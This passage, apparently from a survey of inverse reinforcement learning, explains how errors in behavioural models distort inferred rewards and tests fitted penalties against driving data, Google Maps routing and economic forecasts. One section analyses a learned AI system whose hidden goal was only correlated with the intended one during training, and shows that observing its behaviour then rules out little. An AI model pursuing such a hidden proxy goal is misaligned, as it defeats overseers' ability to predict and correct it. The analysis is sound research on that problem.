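Believing the false rumour that the fast road floods is an error about information. Suppose drivers believe there is a 10% chance of a flood, which would delay them by an hour. They expect to lose six minutes on average, so 27% of them take the fast road, the same share as if they disliked the dark as much as a six-minute delay. A forecaster who assumes that drivers know the road is safe will conclude that they dislike the dark. If the town then publishes its flood records and drivers believe them, use of the fast road rises to 88%, but the forecaster still predicts 27%.

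Biases can hide a real preference as well as suggest a false one. At the junction in the previous section, the road beyond X had a reward of −3, and 8% of drivers went left. Suppose the drivers don't think ahead and compare only the first stretch of each route, −1.5 on the left and −1 on the right. Then 38% go left. A forecaster who assumes they plan ahead, and knows every other reward, can explain this figure only by giving the road beyond X a reward of −1. The forecaster therefore concludes that this road is no worse than the road beyond Y, although the drivers strongly dislike it. Once the drivers get navigation systems that add up the whole trip, only 8% will go left, but the forecaster will still predict 38%.

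Logit choice does not protect against this, because it treats each mistake as a separate accident. An agent that picks a worse option 10% of the time by chance will pick it ten times in a row about once in ten billion attempts, so a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite two 2015 papers in which Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman demonstrated the problem and addressed it by inferring biases and preferences together, using planners with specific faults such as short-sightedness. This method works for faults that the researcher has thought of.

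Long-term plans, like the 99 days of boring work in the first section, cause trouble partly because most available data, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, consists of short records of many different people. Following each person until they reach their goal would resolve this.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. They suppose that an agent behaves according to one model while the forecaster, who has unlimited data, assumes another. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

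A forecaster who assumes perfect optimality cannot explain any choice as an error. If even one driver in a hundred takes the dark road, the forecaster must conclude that both roads are equally good.

Logit choice does much better, at least in the version where the agent plans as if its later choices will be perfect. Whatever exact formula the agent's choices follow, the inferred reward has the correct optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the agent follows the logit formula and the forecaster is wrong about at most the noise level. This stricter result also holds for agents that allow for their own later noise.

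An error about the noise is harmless when it multiplies every part of the reward by the same number, but it can matter when only the penalty is fitted. The planner in the first section fixed the value of a minute at −0.5 and fitted only the penalty. Suppose drivers' choices are twice as noisy as the planner assumes, so that differences in value have half the effect. The traffic count of 27% then implies a penalty of eight minutes, not six. If the fast road later takes 17 minutes and the slow road still takes 24, the planner predicts that 62% of drivers will use the fast road, but only 44% do. Fitting the value of a minute along with the penalty would avoid the error if the data include trips of different lengths.

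### Small errors with large effects

The 2023 paper also showed that a forecaster with the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities can't be sure of finding the best policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even an assumption close to the truth can lead to a very different reward, contrary to what they had supposed a year earlier. They measured the error on the scale from 0 to 1 described in the previous section, where two rewards 0.5 apart are almost unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, an error below 0.5 can't be guaranteed unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. The same is true of transition probabilities.

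The error can be large because large rewards may cancel each other. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads that are alike except that one is free and the other charges a deposit of 99 and refunds 100 one step later. The driver's discount factor is 0.99, so the refund is worth 99 to him when he pays the deposit. The payments cancel, and he takes each road half the time. A forecaster who knows about the payments but assumes a discount factor of 0.98 values the refund at 98, and so expects him to take the deposit road on only 27% of trips. To explain the actual 50%, the forecaster adds a bonus of 1 for the deposit road.

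If the payments are ten times larger, the bonus is ten times larger too. When the town abolishes the deposit and the refund, the driver still takes each road half the time. But because of an error of 0.01 in the discount factor, the forecaster predicts that the driver will take the former deposit road 73% of the time with the original payments and nearly 100% of the time with the larger ones.

Errors in transition probabilities work the same way. If a breakdown costs 100 and the forecaster puts its probability at 2% when it is really 1%, the fitted penalty is wrong by 1.

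Skalse and Abate found a similar problem with errors in the observed behaviour. Under any behavioural model in which small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, a tiny error in the observed probabilities can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of almost 1 from the true reward. For example, a driver who goes left on 50.1% of trips and one who goes left on 49.9% have opposite preferences, but nobody could tell them apart from a realistic traffic count.

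This last result arises partly because the measure of distance ignores how strongly an agent cares. A forecaster who confuses the two drivers will predict their trips almost perfectly. Skalse and Abate accept that other measures might allow weaker guarantees, and that limiting the possible rewards might exclude the worst cases. A forecaster with a short list of features can also test for the problem by refitting the model with slightly different discount factors. If the penalty hardly changes, the features probably don't contain large rewards that cancel.

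### Agents that are still learning

The proofs so far concern agents with settled habits, but many agents are still learning what they like. Suppose a newcomer to the town takes the fast road on 88% of trips in the first month, not knowing that it is dark, and on 27% after finding out. A forecaster who pools the first two months sees 57% and fits a penalty of 3.4 minutes instead of six. After a year, the pooled figure is 32% and the fitted penalty is 5.5 minutes, so the effect of the early mistakes gradually fades.

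In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied when this works in general. They start with a weak assumption about the agent's *regret*, which is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy would have. An agent is a *no-regret learner* if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

A forecaster can easily learn such an agent's best action by assuming it is whatever the agent did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a forecaster who acts on this assumption loses at most 1 more in total than the agent does. When there are several states, the forecaster copies the agent's last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

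A forecaster cannot learn how much better that action is, for the same reason as with the driver who never went left at the junction. An agent that always takes the lit road has no regret whether that road is far better or only equally good, so a forecaster must go on making large errors in at least one of the two cases, however long the record is. With the original travel times, a forecaster can infer only that such a driver's penalty for the dark road is worth at least four minutes, which isn't enough to predict what the driver will do if the fast road becomes ten minutes faster.

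Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a much better result for an agent that settles into logit choice. They assume that its estimates of the rewards approach the true values quickly enough, and that the forecaster knows its noise level. The forecaster computes the share $p_t(a)$ of past choices that went to each action $a$, and estimates the reward as

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\right) + \frac{\sigma}{k}$$

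where $k$ is the number of actions, $\beta$ is higher when the choices are less noisy, and $\sigma$ is the sum of all the rewards. Adding the same number to every reward would change no choices, so the forecaster has to fix this sum by convention, a step called *normalisation*. With shares of 27% and 73%, $\beta = 1$ and a sum of zero, the formula gives −0.5 for the fast road and 0.5 for the slow one, the difference of 1 that the planner found.

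If the agent learns at a typical rate, the forecaster's average error shrinks towards zero, but slowly when the agent rarely takes some action, because data on that action are sparse. In problems with several states, the method recovers the total value of each action, including the value of what follows, and needs a separate normalisation in each state. It therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity about where along a route the reward belongs.

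The better result holds only for a learner that eventually knows its own rewards perfectly but still chooses noisily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that this is not a realistic model of people with limited abilities. If an agent stops making mistakes once it has learned, a forecaster does best to record its choices while they still vary.

### An agent with its own picture of the world

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can be unpredictable if the forecaster doesn't know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that acts on a *causal model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what. Its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the environment where it has been observed. The forecaster also knows what the system is trying to achieve and sees how often it succeeds, so only the causal model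 is hidden.

In their example, a system chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B, and aims to cure as many patients as possible. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. The forecaster wants to know which treatment the system will choose.

The table shows two causal models that the system might have. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can see. Each entry lists the treatments that work.

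| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, first model | Works with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |
| **Cured by A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Cured by B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Without the drug, the two models agree about every patient, so no amount of data from that setting can show which one the system has. With the drug, a system with the first model chooses B and a system with the second chooses A. They choose differently because they made different assumptions about a case the evidence didn't cover, not because either is confused.

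The data still limit what the system can believe. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already have good blood pressure. A cures half of them and B cures all of them, which is 20% and 40% of all patients. The other 60% of patients could respond in any way. In the worst case for B, they all recover with A and none recover with B, so B cures 40% and A cures 80%, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for A, they all recover with B and none recover with A, so A cures 20% and B cures 100%, a difference of −0.8. Since each treatment could be worse than the other, the forecaster can't rule out either.

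Bellot and colleagues prove that the forecaster can rule out an action exactly when some other action is better even in its own worst case. When the outcome is a cure and the system knows nothing else about individual patients, the condition for ruling out action $d^*$ is that some action $d$ satisfies

$$P_{d}(Y=1, Z=z) > P_{d^*}(Y=1, Z=z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(Z=z)$$

Here $Y=1$ means a cure, $Z=z$ is the condition that the new setting imposes on everyone (good blood pressure), and each $P$ is a probability in the old setting under the action in its subscript. The left side counts only cures already seen under that condition. The right side adds every patient for whom the condition is new, as if $d^*$ would cure them all. If the inequality doesn't hold, there are always two causal models that fit the data but imply different best actions.

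Predictions are therefore safer when the new setting resembles something common in the old one. Suppose that 80% of patients had good blood pressure without the drug, and that in this group B still cured everyone and A cured half. Then B would cure at least 80% of patients with the drug and A at most 60%, so the forecaster could rule out A. With these cure rates, ruling out A this way requires more than two-thirds of patients to have good blood pressure without the drug.

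Data from several environments narrow the range of possible beliefs, and so do plausible assumptions about causes. Prediction becomes impossible when the system learns that something will change but not how. If it learns only that blood pressure will work differently, for example, no data from the old setting can rule out any action. Bellot and colleagues also show that a forecaster can't infer some of the system's beliefs from its behaviour alone. One is its belief about whether a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different group, a common criterion for fairness.

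The results so far assume that the system's beliefs about the old setting are exactly right. If the believed probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the worst cases become −0.55 and −0.88. The system may also ignore small differences between actions, in which case the forecaster can rule out an action only if it is worse by more than some margin.

### When the preferences are hidden too

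The main results of Bellot and colleagues assume that the system's beliefs are unknown but its goal is known. The forecaster knows that the system wants cures and can count them. But a learned agent may have acquired a different goal that was only correlated with cures during training. If the forecaster knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both worst cases fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and observing the agent's behaviour rules out nothing.

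Bellot and colleagues show that a partial link between the goals helps a little. Such a link could mean that whenever a treatment cures a patient, the system's own goal has at least a 90% chance of also being met.

| What the forecaster assumes | B compared with A, at worst | A compared with B, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is cures, and beliefs about the old setting are exact | −0.4 | −0.8 |
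| The goal is cures, and those beliefs are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The goal is hidden, but cures meet it at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The goal is hidden, with no known link to cures | −1 | −1 |

Even if cures always met the hidden goal, their formula would give −0.6 for B, not −0.4. The assumption also doesn't rule out the goal being met when a patient stays ill. The 90% figure has to come from somewhere other than the choices the forecaster is trying to explain.

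A fitted penalty is one way to supply the missing preference. In the case where 80% of patients have good blood pressure, B is better than A by at least 0.2 in cures. This rules out A only if any preference the system itself has for A is worth less than 0.2. The past choices used to fit the penalty may suggest that any such preference is small, but they can't show that it will be equally small once the patients are taking the drug.

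## Field data on drivers: travel time, penalties and chosen routes

Driving data is good for testing fitted penalties because travel time is an obvious proxy objective and records are plentiful. Phones and satellite trackers record where people drive, so researchers can compare the route a driver took with the fastest route for that trip.

### How often drivers take the fastest route

*Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (Zhu and Levinson, 2015) analyses 25,157 trips by 143 volunteer drivers in Minneapolis–St Paul, recorded over up to 13 weeks in 2008 by satellite trackers in their cars. The same tracking data provided traffic speeds, so the travel times came mostly from measurements rather than a traffic model.

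Only 34% of the trips followed the fastest route exactly, and 40% did when differences of up to a tenth were allowed. These percentages overstate how strongly drivers prefer the fastest route, because many short trips have only one sensible route. Among trips to and from work, which are longer, 13.5% matched the fastest route exactly and 21.7% matched it within a tenth.

Yet about half of the trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route therefore predicts their driving time well but their choice of roads poorly, and a town needs to know which roads people use when it plans street lights.

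A second field test, *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, found that about 28% of routes matched the fastest path exactly, and 38% matched it to within a tenth. The figures were almost the same when the fastest path was calculated as if the roads were empty. For trips to work in Minneapolis, the fastest path on empty roads matched 16% of the routes commuters used, compared with 9% for the fastest path by real travel times, again to within a tenth. Perhaps some drivers choose routes by how fast the roads are when clear. If so, part of the error comes from the forecaster's assumptions about what drivers know, rather than about what they want.

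Even drivers who chose routes at random would seem to be giving up time for something, because no route is faster than the fastest one. Evidence of an omitted factor therefore has to come from a pattern in the roads drivers choose. Zhu and Levinson found such a pattern by testing a rule that counts each minute on a freeway once, on an expressway twice and on any other road four times. This rule matched 12% of the commuters' routes, while the opposite rule, which counts freeway minutes four times, matched 2%.

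### Hand-tuned and fitted penalties at Google

Companies that recommend routes have long used penalties like these. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a post for Google, lists tolls, directness and road surface among the things drivers weigh against arrival time. The main test of whether fitted penalties improve on those set by hand is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which Barnes, Abueg and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024.

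The researchers used two weeks of trips by people navigating with Google Maps, 110 million for fitting and 10 million for testing. The test trips took place on different days from the fitting trips but on the same road network. To save computing time, the researchers compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Kolkata, Manchester and Orlando, and then used the best method to fit a worldwide model for driving.

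Each model predicts one route per trip, the best one according to its objective. An *exact match* means that every road segment is right, which is hard when the average drive has about 100 segments. *Overlap*, a more forgiving measure, is the number of segments that the predicted and real routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

The simplest model uses travel time alone. The second adds penalties that Google's staff had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The rest use penalties fitted to observed behaviour. The linear model has a weight for each feature of a road, and the neural network can combine the features in more complicated ways. Each *free term* is a separate number for one road segment, whatever its features, and there are 360 million of them worldwide.

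| Objective | Driving, exact match | Driving, overlap | Two-wheelers, exact match | Two-wheelers, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 65.7% | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| Fitted linear reward | 45.5% | 69.7% | 49.4% | 73.2% |
| Fitted neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| Fitted free terms | 49.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 75.2% |
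| Neural network plus free terms | 50.3% | 70.9% | 55.6% | 75.9% |

All the fitted rows use an algorithm by Barnes and colleagues, which assumes that drivers choose noisily among the roads a limited distance ahead and take the best route after that. Using ordinary logit choice instead made only a small difference, with the linear reward matching 45.2% of drives. But an older method that assumes drivers always take the best route matched only 42.4% with the same linear reward, slightly less than the penalties set by hand, so choosing the wrong behavioural model could cancel the whole benefit of fitting.

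Hand-tuning had mixed results. For two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, the hand-tuned penalties increased the predicted routes' average overlap with the real ones but slightly reduced exact matches. Penalties that suit cars may not suit mopeds, since a U-turn is easier on a moped than in a car.

The study's headline gains of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers are relative to the hand-tuned baseline. The driving figure is for the worldwide model, which raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, or by 6.8 percentage points. For two-wheelers in the nine areas, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, or by 10.9 points. (These accuracies imply gains of 15.8% and 24.3%, slightly different from the headline figures.) Relative to travel time alone, the gains would be about 27% for driving and 23% for two-wheelers.

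Another problem is that the drivers were navigating with Google Maps, so many may just have been following its suggestions. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on inferring travel preferences, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that routes selected by a platform may not reveal what the population prefers. To the extent that drivers followed the app's suggestions, the fit recovers Google's earlier objective instead of theirs.

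### The half that the models get wrong

The best model mispredicts about half of all drives, but some of these errors are unavoidable. In the two-road example, even a planner with exactly the right penalty would predict only 73% of trips correctly. Real drives have many more possible routes, and two drivers with the same start and destination may choose differently.

Barnes and colleagues also gave everyone in a region the same preferences and estimated travel times from past traffic rather than live conditions. If a driver left his usual road to avoid a jam, his route therefore counts as a prediction error. Nobody knows how much of the missing half a better penalty could recover.

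Exact matches are the wrong measure for someone who wants to forecast traffic rather than recommend routes. A forecaster needs the share of drivers on each road, so the model's probabilities must be right. The study measures this with the *negative log-likelihood*, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the routes drivers took. It was 3.9 for the linear reward, 2.9 for the network plus free terms, and 26.7 for the free terms alone. The free terms alone predicted the exact route more often than the linear reward did, but when their prediction was wrong, they gave far too little probability to the route the driver took.

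### A gate in Nottingham

More than half of the improvement over the hand-tuned penalties for driving came from adding free terms to the network, and these terms can correct errors in the map. Barnes and colleagues describe a road in Nottingham that Google's map listed as private property because it has a gate, although the gate never closes. The listing gave the road a large penalty, so the model routed drivers along a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the road, so the fit gave that segment a large bonus, which cancelled the mistaken penalty.

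The bonus for driving through gates improved the predictions, but it measures an error in the map rather than any liking for gates among Nottingham drivers.

Two more examples, with free terms among the largest in their regions, also concern access. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open although plastic posts blocked it, and the fit gave it a large penalty. In Syracuse, a segment like the one in Nottingham received a bonus, but the Syracuse road does close occasionally.

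A term like this is only right while the error that produced it remains. If someone corrects the Nottingham listing but keeps the old bonus, the model will score the road too highly and send too many drivers down it. If the owner starts locking the gate, the model will keep sending drivers there until new trips change the fit. Tran and colleagues recommend removing a closed road from the available options instead of giving it a large penalty, because the model can still choose a penalized road. That works for closures that somebody knows about. The free terms in Nottingham and Spokane were useful because the map was wrong, and the best use of a very large term may be to identify places where mapmakers should check for errors.

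### Other regions and new roads

Testing on later trips over the same roads can't reveal these problems, because the map's errors are the same in both sets of trips. Barnes and colleagues fitted a separate model for each region. In a harder test, they used a model outside its own region, and its accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but it could also come from differences in traffic or in how the map records roads. Tran and colleagues warn that a learned reward may absorb such local conditions.

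The drop was one reason Barnes and colleagues rejected fitting a model in a small area and using it worldwide, which would have taken less computation. They also rejected it because free terms can't be transferred to other areas. Unlike a weight on unpaved roads, which applies to any unpaved road, a term for one street in Nottingham has no meaning in Leeds.

Free terms also can't be fitted for a new road, because nobody has driven on it yet. The forecaster has to rely on general features, and the models that used only those features matched at most 46.3% of drives, even on the roads used to fit them.

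A less drastic test keeps the same roads but changes the destinations. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, did this with taxi records from Shanghai. Their learned reward predicted routes better than conventional choice models did, even for destinations missing from the data used to fit it. This is evidence that the reward captures more than a list of familiar trips, but as Tran and colleagues note, it doesn't establish that the reward would hold in another city or under another transport policy.

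### Giving each driver separate costs

*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) uses 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul to try to explain why drivers facing the same traffic choose different routes. For each trip, a neural network estimates the penalty the driver seems to attach to each road, based on the traffic, the departure time, the buildings near both ends of the trip and the driver's past habits, such as how sharply they accelerate. The predicted route is the one with the lowest total penalty.

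On trips held back for testing, the predicted and real routes overlapped by 67% on average, against 42% to 53% for five other models. The margin is approximate because the models produce different kinds of output, which Kim and colleagues had to score in different ways. Driving habits contributed little. Without them, overlap fell by less than one percentage point across all test trips, and by about three points on trips between places where drivers used many different routes.

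Many sets of costs produce the same best route, and how Kim and colleagues chose among them had a much larger effect. They penalised the network for costs that were far from measured travel times. Removing this penalty reduced overlap from 67% to 51%, a larger drop than from removing any other part of the model they tested.

The restriction also affects what we can infer about drivers from the estimated costs. These costs differed from measured times mainly near the start, the destination and the roads between them. Kim and colleagues conclude that drivers form their own view of the roads relevant to a trip and ignore the rest. But the restriction alone could produce this pattern. The cost of a road on the far side of the city hardly ever affects which route has the lowest total cost, so fitting the network to the observed route rarely moves that road's cost away from its measured time.

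The Seoul test trips were a random fifth of the data and used the same roads as the rest, so they don't show how the penalties would change after a new toll or a closure. Tran and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found little evidence from actual interventions for any method of this kind.

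## Economic models fitted before a change and checked after it

The driving studies mostly tested penalties on later trips over the same roads. Economists can sometimes run the harder test of predicting behaviour in a changed setting, because governments and firms change the rules people live under. They fit a model to behaviour under the old rules, predict behaviour under the new ones, and compare the prediction with what people then do.

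### Lucas's argument and the reply to it

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known reason to expect such forecasts to fail. Governments at the time compared policies using fitted relations between quantities such as income and spending, and assumed that these relations would hold under a new policy. Lucas objected that the relations come from people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change the relation used to predict its effects.

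Suppose households spend 90% of any extra income that they expect to last, but only 10% of a one-off payment. If every past tax cut was permanent, a forecaster will find that households spend $90 of each extra $100. The government then sends each household a one-off cheque for $100. The forecaster predicts that each household will spend $90 of it, but they spend only $10.

Economists usually respond by fitting people's preferences instead of the relation. A household that prefers steady spending from year to year will spend most of a lasting rise in income and save most of a single cheque, so one preference explains both figures. Rawat and Rust give this as a main reason economists infer preferences. A model without them can forecast a policy's effects only if similar policies have varied enough in the past, whereas a model of preferences can be applied to a policy with no close precedent.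 But this approach assumes that the forecaster has found the real preferences and that the change does not alter them.

*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes two earlier studies that compared the approaches. In the first, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) studied a firm whose pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered workers over 55 a bonus for retiring. A model of workers who plan ahead, fitted only to earlier data, forecast the effect of the bonus better than a statistical formula that didn't include preferences.

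The second study, by Keane and Wolpin in 1997, had mixed results. They fitted a model of career choice to men aged 16 to 26 and forecast the men's occupations at 27 to 44. The model of preferences did better than the competing model for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar ones. Todd and Wolpin consider this a weaker test, because careers follow strong age trends that the models include, so even a poor model may forecast them well.

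### A railway that did not exist yet

In the early 1970s, while San Francisco was building an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would use it. McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on models of choice, describes the project in an article for Access Magazine.

Planners at the time relied on *gravity models*, which divide a city into zones. The predicted traffic between two zones grows with the number of people and jobs in them and shrinks with the travel time between them, much as gravity weakens with distance. These models are useful for tracking flows, but they leave out details about individuals, such as whether someone has a car available, and they give little guidance about a new kind of transport.

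McFadden's team modelled individual travellers' choices with a logit model. They surveyed commuters in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. Before BART, commuters could drive alone, share a car, or take a bus that they reached on foot or by car. To make the forecast, the team added three train options, in which commuters reached the station on foot, by car or by bus.

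The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden says it was based loosely on gravity calculations, with some boosterism mixed in. His team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

The train raises the same problem as the third road in the first section, so the forecaster has to borrow a constant for its unmeasured features. Suppose 80% of commuters drive and 20% take the bus. Times and fares account for part of the gap, and a fitted penalty of 1 on the bus accounts for the rest, perhaps because buses are crowded. The train will have the same times and fares as the bus. If the forecaster also gives it the bus's penalty, the logit formula predicts that 17% of commuters will take the train. If the forecaster decides that the penalty applies only to buses, the predicted share is 35%.

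Under the logit formula, a new option also takes the same proportion of users from every existing one. In the first of these forecasts, the train takes a sixth of the drivers and a sixth of the bus passengers. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It makes forecasts for new options possible, because the odds between the old options don't change, but it is often unrealistic. A train is more like a bus than a car, so bus passengers are probably more likely to switch than drivers. A logit forecast would then overestimate the number of people who keep taking the bus.

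McFadden's team overestimated bus use once BART was running. This property of the formula would produce such an error, but so could other things. The team also overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching stations by car or bus. McFadden concedes that they were, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons".

The success was therefore narrower than the match between 6.3% and 6.2% suggests. Errors in the parts of a forecast can cancel in the total, so this one would have helped a city estimate how many passengers to expect but not decide whether its stations needed car parks.

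McFadden thinks forecasters have since learned to handle unfamiliar options better by asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations. The answers can show how people see a new option before anyone has used it. He also thinks simple models of self-interest are often roughly right even though people misjudge their options, because people learn rules that keep them from acting clearly against their own interests.

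### Paying Mexican families to send children to school

A randomised experiment gives a stricter test, since it shows what would have happened without the change. In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The government tried it out in 506 rural villages, choosing 320 at random to receive payments from autumn 1998 and using the other 186 as a control group. The monthly payment increased with the child's school year, from 70 pesos in the third year of primary school to 255 pesos for a girl, or 225 for a boy, in the last year of junior secondary school. With some smaller benefits, the money came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

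Todd and Wolpin tested whether a model could predict the effect of the payments on school attendance without data from any family already receiving them. They fitted the model to data from the control families and to data collected from the other families before the payments began. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), the journal version, describes the same test.

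The obvious obstacle was that school was free for everyone, so no family's behaviour showed how it would respond to a different price. But some older children worked for pay, and a child at school gives up a wage. Todd and Wolpin used that wage as the price of school. In a simplified version of their model, a family sends its child to school if it values schooling more than the lost wage. The share of families that do so is

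$$P(\text{school}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha + b - w}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $w$ is the child's wage, $b$ is the subsidy, $\alpha$ is the average value that families place on schooling, $\sigma$ is how widely that value varies, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a share. Only the difference between $b$ and $w$ matters, so a subsidy has the same effect as an equal cut in the wage.

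Suppose families value a year of school at 10,000 pesos on average, with a standard deviation of 4,000. When a child could earn 8,000 pesos, 69% of families choose school. A subsidy of 2,000 pesos raises this to 84%, the same share as among unsubsidised families whose children could earn only 6,000. The forecaster can therefore estimate the effect of the subsidy by comparing families that face different wages.

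The comparison is misleading if families facing low wages also value school differently. Todd and Wolpin rely partly on the distance from the village to a city, which affects wages but, they assume, doesn't directly affect parents' preferences. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, parents near a city see more jobs that require schooling.

In Todd and Wolpin's full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child between 6 and 15 will go to school, work (from age 12) or stay at home. The parents look ahead but can't save or borrow. Many terms in the parents' preferences are fitted penalties, such as one for distance to a secondary school. The model also has three hidden types of household, which differ in how much they value schooling. Todd and Wolpin chose the form of the preferences partly by seeing what fitted the data, and they point out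 that this makes a good fit to the same data less convincing.

They measured the experiment's effect in three ways: they compared 1998 attendance between the two groups of villages, compared attendance in the subsidised villages before and after the payments, and subtracted the 1997 difference between the groups from the 1998 difference. For the forecast, they subtracted the actual attendance of three unsubsidised groups from the predicted attendance with the subsidy. The table gives the lowest and highest figures, in percentage points.

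| Children aged 12 to 15 | Effect in the experiment | Effect forecast by the model |
|---|---|---|
| All girls | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Girls behind in school | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| All boys | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Boys behind in school | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |

The forecast was good for girls overall, somewhat low for girls who were behind in school, and too high for boys. The error for boys may be partly due to chance, because the experiment's estimates for boys are imprecise. Todd and Wolpin studied only families who didn't own land that they could farm commercially. When researchers included families who did, the effects on boys were larger and similar to those on girls.

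The model looks better than this when judged by attendance itself. It predicted that 77.1% of subsidised boys aged 12 to 15 would attend in 1998, and 76.3% did. But it also estimated that the subsidy raised these boys' attendance by 12.1 points, which implies that only 65% would have attended without it. The experiment indicates that between 69.5% and 73.2% would have. The model underestimated attendance without the subsidy and overestimated the subsidy's effect, and these errors nearly cancelled, so a check of the final attendance rate alone would have missed both.

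The errors did not cancel for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The model predicted attendance 7.2 points too high for girls and 8.4 points too high for boys. These children were deciding whether to go on to secondary school, where the programme paid most. However, the subsidised sample included fewer than 100 girls and fewer than 100 boys from this group.

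The forecast depends on parents treating a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2009) studies the same programme with a model that lets the two have different effects. The model can correct for an error in this assumption, but estimating the difference requires data on families that received the subsidy, so nobody could have fitted the model before the programme began.

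Todd and Wolpin also forecast the effects of programmes that Mexico had not tried. Almost all younger children already attended school, so the government could stop paying for the early grades and use the money to raise the later payments by 43%. In the model, this would increase the programme's effect on total schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. If the government dropped the early payments without raising the later ones, about 30% of the programme's gain in schooling would disappear, because money paid for a younger child also helps a family keep an older one in school.

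The experiment supports some of these forecasts more than others. Changing the size of a monthly payment is close to what it tested. Todd and Wolpin also forecast the effect of a 30,000-peso bonus for finishing junior secondary school, and that forecast depends on how much parents care about money they will receive years later. The experiment tested this much less directly, since its payments came while the child was at school.

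Expanding a programme can also raise children's wages, because employers may have to pay more if many children leave work for school. Families would then give up more income by sending a child to school. In the model, a 25% rise in children's wages would leave 85% of the original gain in schooling for girls and 69% for boys. Todd and Wolpin call this calculation illustrative, because they don't know how much wages would rise.

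### Working out a firm's costs from its prices

The Mexican study could use reported wages, but in other markets the forecaster has to infer the costs too. When two competitors plan to merge, competition authorities sometimes use *merger simulation* to predict the effect on prices. The forecaster estimates how customers respond to prices, assumes that firms maximise profit, and then chooses the costs that make current prices the most profitable. These costs work like fitted penalties and reproduce current prices exactly.

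Suppose two firms sell similar biscuits at a price of 60. Each firm sells 100 packets minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If the firms set prices independently, 60 is the best price for each when a packet costs 40 to make. After a merger, the owner no longer gains when one brand takes customers from the other, so the best price rises to 70.

But the firms may already have been coordinating their prices. In that case, a cost of 20 would explain the price of 60 equally well, and the merger would not change the price. Both costs fit the same prices because each assumes a different model of how the firms behave.

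If the price rises to 70 after the merger, that is good evidence against the second account, in which the firms were already coordinating. If it stays at 60, the firms may have been coordinating, or the merger may have lowered production costs. For independent firms with an original cost of 40, a merger that cut the cost to 20 would also leave the price at 60. The firms' financial records would help to separate these explanations, but more data on prices before the merger might not.

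### Farms that grow more crops than the model predicts

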